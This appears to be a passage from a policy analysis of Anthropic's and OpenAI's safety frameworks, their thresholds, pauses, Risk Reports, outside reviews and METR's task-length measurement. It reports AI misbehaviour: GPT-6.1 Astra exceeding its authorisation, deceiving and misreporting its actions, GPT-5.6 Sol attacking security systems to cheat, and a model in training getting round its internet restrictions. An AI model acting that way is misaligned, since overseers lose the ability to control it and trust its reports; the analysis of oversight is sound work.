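After the first year, Anthropic reported four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some tests without amending the policy that named them. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The policy also required tests to show that the model would stay below the threshold if its scale increased sixfold, and the tests in one area were not designed to show this.

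Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexibility. It doubled the testing interval to six months so that staff would not rush elicitation, which was a reasonable response to missing a deadline by three days. The missing elicitation techniques were potentially more serious, because weak elicitation can fail to reveal that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic itself decided how much the omission mattered.

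### Claude Opus 4 and an unclear result

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had with every earlier model. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards while it continued to study the question.

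Anthropic had outlined its plans for the deployment safeguards in October 2024. The plans included access rules for different kinds of user, and classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous material, to screen requests and answers while the main model is writing. They also included slower monitoring of finished conversations and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's protections. The security plans included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights.

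Anthropic in effect lowered its threshold, as in the Heron example, by acting because it could not rule out a crossing. It still released Opus 4, with safeguards that were ready and mainly affected customers who asked about a narrow set of weapons. If the policy had required Anthropic to withhold the model, the same caution would have prevented the launch. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company will act on an unclear result when doing so does little harm to its business, but weak evidence of what it would do otherwise.

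Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet. The previous version of the policy had excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded attacks by any insider working for a foreign state, and by sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the revision minor, and few companies could reliably stop such people. Even so, a requirement binds a company less tightly if the company can edit it shortly before having to meet it.

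Another unclear result, about AI research, followed in February 2026. The policy then had a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an affirmative case explaining how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that did not contain this threshold.

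### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares it with the version it replaced.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a threshold for chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards required for that level | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
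| The required safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the exception for competitors applies | No promise to pause |
| Weights need protection from theft by states | Stronger security required at higher levels | Stronger security recommended to the whole industry |
| AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | Affirmative case about misaligned goals | No such threshold |
| AI dramatically accelerates AI progress | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 | Pursue the relevant goals in a published roadmap |

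The existing safeguards stayed in place, so the change weakened only what Anthropic had promised for more capable models. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and will add stronger safeguards if others do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard, provided the cost is comparable. If two companies followed this rule and neither had a clear lead, neither would have to strengthen its safeguards first.

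Anthropic describes the safety goals in its published roadmap as "no hard commitments", but some are quite specific. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to build an internal method that found jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal. A goal with a deadline and a stated comparison is easier to check than a promise of "adequate" safeguards, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

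Three smaller revisions followed within about three months. Version 3.1 defined the new threshold for AI research as a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, because some readers had taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, which adds no binding commitment because a company with no policy has the same freedom. Version 3.2 gave the trust new powers, and version 3.3, effective from 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

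### Risk Reports, outside reviewers and the trust

Version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause with Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models, as well as any internal-only models that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic estimates the overall risk and the marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what already exists, and gives its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic could find the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed, as long as it explained why.

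Risk Reports are closer to an advisory threshold with a duty to publish reasons than to a presumptive threshold, which would make withholding the model the default. The experience of the bail courts suggests that the effect of such a duty depends heavily on who reads the reasons and what they can do about them.

Version 3.0 requires others to approve or review a Risk Report only in special cases. The board and the trust must approve the report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk. An independent third party must review it if Anthropic has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that the model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. Version 3.2 lets the trust request an outside review in other cases and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers,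 and entitles it to regular briefings.

The trust can therefore obstruct a decision based on marginal risk by refusing to approve the report. Its other powers let it get information and control who checks the company's work, but they don't let it veto releases.

### The argument over dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had promoted if-then commitments for years. His main reason for retreating from them was that one company cannot control a risk that depends on every developer. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose influence and some of its ability to do safety research. The policy's introduction says this "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

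Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary policies would show governments what to require, and that regulation would then bind everyone. By 2026 he thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. He also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 safeguards had taken, and argued that the strongest security standards were not yet achievable, so a promise to meet them or stop would in effect be a promise to stop.

His argument about incentives bears most directly on whether thresholds should bind. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it and so to give the public a misleading picture of the risk. If the consequences of a crossing are less burdensome, the company can be more candid about it.

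Critics objected less to the reasoning than to the change itself. Anthropic's employees had defended the old policy as the company's way of binding itself, and one critic recalled hearing this from them more than a dozen times. Others said that people had relied on the promise when choosing jobs. The critics argued that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when its competitors did, it could have written that. They added that a promise to pause is not a commitment if the company can cancel it as soon as pausing becomes inconvenient.

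Karnofsky conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was making a firm promise, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he denied that it had broken its word. He had always regarded the policy as a first attempt at a new kind of risk management that should change substantially with experience, and his own earlier writing had discussed exceptions for cases where competitors ignored the rules. He was also surprised by how few critics could say exactly who had promised them what.

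The texts partly support each side. The policy included the exception for competitors from October 2024, so a careful reader of that version could not have thought the pause was unconditional. But the 2023 version's exception was for extreme emergencies, so anyone who relied on that version had good reason to expect Anthropic to pause even if its rivals did not. Neither version gave readers reason to expect that Anthropic would remove the pause altogether.

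Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but later took a more favourable view. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

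Williams and Freund also see drawbacks. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of a promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps government action, but releasing it with a frank Risk Report will not cause the same reaction. Other companies might weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Since Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact, it will largely be "grading its own homework". Among other things, they suggest that the board should have to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level.

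Their three options leave out a presumptive pause. Anthropic could have kept withholding a model as the default and allowed an override for competitive reasons, provided that the trust approved the reasons and an outside reviewer checked them. Anthropic would then have been honest that it might not stop alone, as Williams and Freund wanted, while those who wanted to proceed would still have had to justify it. The incentive to understate a model's abilities would have remained, but it would have been weaker than under an automatic pause, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would not have made a pause certain.

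*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin listed version 3.0 of the policy among the actions that made him doubt what the company stood for. He also complained that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework to meet its legal duties, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei replied with examples of costly caution, including strict filtering of biological content and the delayed release of the Mythos model.

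*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. The hold lasted from February to June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, and Amodei thought it had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead. Anthropic therefore delayed a release during the same months in which it was removing its promise to do so. This is evidence against the fear that only a binding rule would make Anthropic wait. The delay is also what one would expect under version 3.0, since Anthropic had a lead it could partly give up.

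### Biological weapons: past CB-1, short of CB-2

Version 3.0 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with a system card, a document on their testing and safeguards. According to the system card, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, which seems at first to contradict Anthropic's judgment.

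The two judgments are compatible, because a model can speed up a skilled team's work on a known weapon without helping it invent a new one. But it is hard to test for this difference, since evaluators have to infer from related tasks and expert opinion whether a model could help design a new weapon.

Anthropic had also revised the definition of CB-2 two weeks earlier, in version 3.3, to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well describe the danger more accurately, and Anthropic disclosed the revision in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Still, changing a threshold so soon before applying it makes the result harder to compare with earlier ones. A presumptive rule could require a reviewer to apply both wordings.

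The judgment on CB-2 mattered less for the release than it would have under the old policy. As Williams and Freund describe version 3.0, Anthropic unconditionally promises the same minimum, ASL-3 safeguards, at each of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Stricter measures, such as giving a "strong argument" that a model does not make catastrophe significantly more likely, are recommendations to the industry. The company therefore had less to lose by admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, as Karnofsky intended, but admitting it would also have protected the public less.

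### A threshold met on expectations

In November 2026, Anthropic admitted in the documents for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold for doubling AI progress through AI-assisted research. In the first amended prospectus, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the second, dated 10 November, the company declared that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met it.

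Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A forecast is a sensible basis for this kind of threshold, because waiting for proof could mean acting after progress had already accelerated. But a forecast is harder to check than a test score, and a different forecaster could have declared the threshold crossed months earlier or later.

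METR had come close to saying that Anthropic was late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The second amendment came five days later. The timing suggests that outside review may have had some influence, but Anthropic had its own analysis under way, and a company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose known risks.

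METR could state its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason for them is serious, because publishing how to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the review was meant to measure. In the meantime, the public has to trust METR, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

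Under version 3.0, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap, but not to stopping training or withholding a model. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic was considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its models.

### The delays of November 2026

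On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models in January instead of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development because he thinks that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. But he wants to slow down enough to manage the risks. Anthropic intends to use the delay of at least six weeks to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which is roughly how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

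Anthropic is both postponing training and withholding finished models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and that some launches have slipped. The CNN report in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes a pause in general releases and quotes Amodei on "costly delays", but Tech Trenches describes a hold on only some newer models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold either began after that date or did not apply to them.

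Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

The hold on releases resembles the 2023 policy in practice, since new models must wait until the safeguards are good enough, but Anthropic chose the hold and can end it at will. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule or can judge when the safeguards have improved enough. It accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in the prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

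These delays weaken the claim that a company cannot slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But the old promise could have required a pause of any length, and a company that can withstand a six-week delay may not survive a year-long one. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 therefore shows that it will accept limited delays at times of its own choosing, but not what it would do if adequate safeguards took much longer.

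For the longer delays, Amodei wants legislation whose measures would include "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is close to the if-then rule Anthropic adopted in 2023, but it would also apply to competitors, and Anthropic could not repeal it.

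## OpenAI's threshold for cyber capability and its two Astra models

OpenAI kept its own if-then rule after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared for the first time that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the rule's highest level, and it began releasing the model two days later. Later that month, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor results on a different kind of test.

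### High, Critical and "halt"

The rule is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk at one of four levels, before and after adding safeguards. "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", OpenAI wrote, as quoted in MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI would develop a model further only if its score after safeguards was "high" or below.

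The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the two lower levels and kept the upper two. OpenAI also stopped repeating the capability tests on models with their safeguards switched on, calling that approach flawed. It now tests what a model can do with its refusals mostly removed, and judges the safeguards separately. The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. In each, OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

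| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |
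| During development | Strong security controls, plus safeguards against the model misbehaving on its own if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk even if OpenAI never releases the model; until it has specified standards for them, "halt further development" |

The halt is the framework's strictest response, but it lasts only until OpenAI specifies what would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard itself. After that, the question is whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

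OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its finding on whether a model has reached a level also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", such as doubts about how well a test works. In the Heron example, the score of 68 would go to a group of experts, who could accept it, discount it or ask for a deeper study. A score below the indicative threshold would not bind them either. They could conclude from it that the model has not reached the level, but the framework does not require them to.

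### Who recommends and who decides

The experts are the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. They assess the model's capability level and its safeguards, then recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone he names, appoints the members for one-year terms, chooses their chair and makes the final decision. He may reject their recommendation or decide without them because, as OpenAI put it, the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

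The duty to give reasons falls mostly on the advisers. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and its employees may ask for a summary. For major releases, it also promises to publish its reasoning for the deployment decision, with redactions where necessary. No clause requires a chief executive who rejects the group's advice to explain why. By contrast, a federal judge who sentences outside the recommended range has to justify that choice to a court that can overturn it.

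As at Amazon, sufficient safeguards are therefore formally mandatory, but the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the group found Astra's safeguards too weak, the chief executive could still judge them sufficient and release the model, and only the board could stop him.

The framework also has a clause for when a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only after rigorously confirming what the competitor had done. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's old exception, which also covered a rival that was on track to pass a threshold.

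But competitors can affect the decision even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a rival has already released a similar model with weak protections, OpenAI's model adds less risk, so safeguards that would have looked insufficient before may now look sufficient. That part of the framework does not require OpenAI to announce that it has reasoned this way.

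### GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve Astra but affected nearly everything OpenAI did with it over the next two months.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

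Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", but OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the clause did not apply. It could also argue that its new controls were the missing standard and that work meeting them could continue. OpenAI did not explain which reading it followed, and both depend on decisions that the framework leaves to the company.

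The restrictions nonetheless delayed work and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covered. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as telling reporters that however long it took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

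It is hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused, because OpenAI was also responding to the July incident. It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The threshold more clearly changed OpenAI's monitoring, even before anyone had established that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI already required monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, citing the possibility that the model had crossed the threshold.

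By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the problems might have leaked into Astra's training data, evaluators built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

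As in the Heron example, the suspected leak could have served as an excuse to discount a high score. OpenAI instead ran a test that the leak could not have affected.

The second finding in the same announcement was that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation that gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

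Both figures are large improvements, but neither shows how much improvement is enough. About one forbidden request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, and OpenAI relies on further layers, such as automated filters and monitoring of risky accounts, to deal with those. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. The announcement gives results for some safeguards but not their thresholds, so readers cannot tell whether Astra passed easily or barely, or whether OpenAI had set the thresholds beforehand.

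The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. A model may behave well in one simulation and badly in another. But if two tests of the same tendency disagree about whether a model is better or worse than its predecessor, a judgment of "sufficient" depends a good deal on which test the decision-maker trusts.

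The release began on 3 September. OpenAI's safety overview described Astra as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed", but OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to its strongest cyber features. It planned to offer them next through a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

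The Critical threshold thus set conditions on the release but did not determine whether it would happen. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards, slow its work and restrict some features, and it did. Once it had judged the safeguards sufficient, it did not have to withhold Astra. The 2025 text allows this, so it is unfair to accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to keep Critical models from the public. It is uncertain whether the 2023 text would have allowed the release, because that depended on the score after safeguards, which OpenAI no longer calculates.

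### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unwritten bar

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In internal tests, the model had sometimes continued a task without asking for permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately.

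Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and also fell short in telling users about its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes her as describing safety and alignment as a matter of trade-offs. According to Mint, part of the trade-off was between persistence and restraint. The new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but training a model to keep going can also make it more likely to exceed what the user allowed.

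No published threshold required this decision. The capability thresholds in the 2025 framework concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it tended to behave. Its tests did not reveal a new ability to attack computers or design weapons.

One requirement in the framework could have supported the decision. A model with High or Critical cyber capability needs safeguards against acting harmfully on its own, and GPT-6.1 Astra probably had at least its predecessor's abilities. One way to meet the requirement is to show that the model "consistently understands and follows user or system instructions", which is hard to show for a model that exceeds its authorisation. But OpenAI also lists other possible arguments, including close monitoring and limits on what the model can reach, so it could have kept the same model and relied on those instead. The framework also sets no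 maximum rate of deception or unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's reported explanations did not refer to the framework either. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. That bar may reflect internal limits, since OpenAI mentioned strengthening its alignment "thresholds" after the July incident, but the company did not publish them. On the public evidence, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra as a matter of judgment rather than by applying a set limit.

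This judgment favoured caution, which complicates the case for replacing discretion with a rule. If passing the capability tests and having the usual safeguards had been enough for release, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People at OpenAI noticed a danger that its thresholds did not cover, and they were free to act on it. A written limit on unauthorised actions could have produced the same result, but someone would have had to think of it first and find a good way to measure those actions.

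The circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to cancel an improved version than it would be for a company to withhold its only competitive model. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just endorsed a call for slower development, and researchers and officials were watching the company closely after the July incident. Because the bar is unwritten, nobody outside OpenAI could tell if the company lowered it for the next release.

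### Pauses after incidents, and the new review stages

OpenAI's longest stops in training did not result from test scores. After the two-week pause that summer, it stopped again in September, when a model in training other than GPT-6.1 Astra got round the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI halted training, tests and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

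The September episode also tested a rule that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. If monitoring software raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. Mint reports that on 20 September an alert came after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the highest priority, they missed the deadline by roughly two hours. Outsiders can at least tell when staff miss a deadline set in minutes, but nobody can measure how far a decision fell short of "sufficient".

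Incidents like these were one reason OpenAI decided in August to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that it wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework, with stronger protection throughout training. The existing framework focuses on deployment decisions, although it also covers some models used only inside the company. According to Constantin, OpenAI had concluded that the document, written mostly in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

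OpenAI had expected to finish the revision before any model reached Critical, but apparently had not done so when Astra did. It designated Astra as Critical two weeks after announcing the rewrite, using the 2025 definition, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI therefore had to work out what a Critical model needed while preparing to release one, a situation that setting requirements in advance is meant to prevent.

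OpenAI described some of the new practices in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It argued there that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

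The guidelines are more concrete and include cleaning the training data, penalising models that cheat to earn rewards, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. OpenAI also recommended "specific blocking thresholds" for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A strict limit is sensible here because a model that can spot a test may behave well only during the test, and evaluators would then have little reason to trust their other results. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not OpenAI employees' use of a model or the model's release.

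On 18 November OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to release, including the safety review before each of the three stages. During research, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. As a model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and controls built into the product. At each stage it asks whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and reach.

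This gives OpenAI more and earlier chances to stop a model. A model that starts to misbehave in training can do harm long before anyone considers releasing it, so a threshold that applies only at release would come too late. But although the review is compulsory, the account doesn't specify any result that must make a model fail.

OpenAI now describes who checks these decisions more loosely. In 2025, the Safety Advisory Group was "responsible for assessing" the safeguards for each deployment under the framework. In its November blog post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. The post is not a policy, and its wording may reflect only the larger number of decisions. But if the new framework adopts that wording, OpenAI could advance a model without consulting the group.

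### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of the evidence behind OpenAI's decisions. The company publishes test results and descriptions of safeguards when it releases a model, researchers can attack the released version, and government bodies test some models themselves. The decisions are much harder to check, because the public cannot tell whether the chief executive followed the Safety Advisory Group's advice on either Astra model unless OpenAI discloses that advice.

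In September Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies had accepted independent assessment of their safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe what each organisation will do:

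- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
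- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

These investigations are useful; METR, for example, may find failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could find that a model deceives people without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group knew about it, or what the chief executive did with the group's advice.

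The access is also narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If other employees approach Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who think a release went ahead against advice from speaking to Apollo. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

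Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Their dismissal may have influenced their view, but the terms support their main point, since they limit access to agreed models, periods and questions, which is less than an employee has. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI may also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons.

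Apollo can publish its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they cannot learn from an ordinary redacted report.

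The work most relevant to release decisions is a second assessment, which OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. For it, Transluce would receive information on how test results inform the decision to release a model.

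## Two measurements a threshold would depend on: agent task length and help with biology

Knowing how a company uses its test results is of little use if the results are unclear. Company thresholds cover, among other things, a model's ability to do long technical tasks unaided and its ability to help a novice with laboratory biology. The first ability matters for cyberattacks and automated AI research. Researchers have measured both with some care, but neither measurement would have settled a release decision.

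### How METR measures task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports each model's time horizon, the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model works on it.

METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who complete a task. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

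1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one.

The curve hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third.

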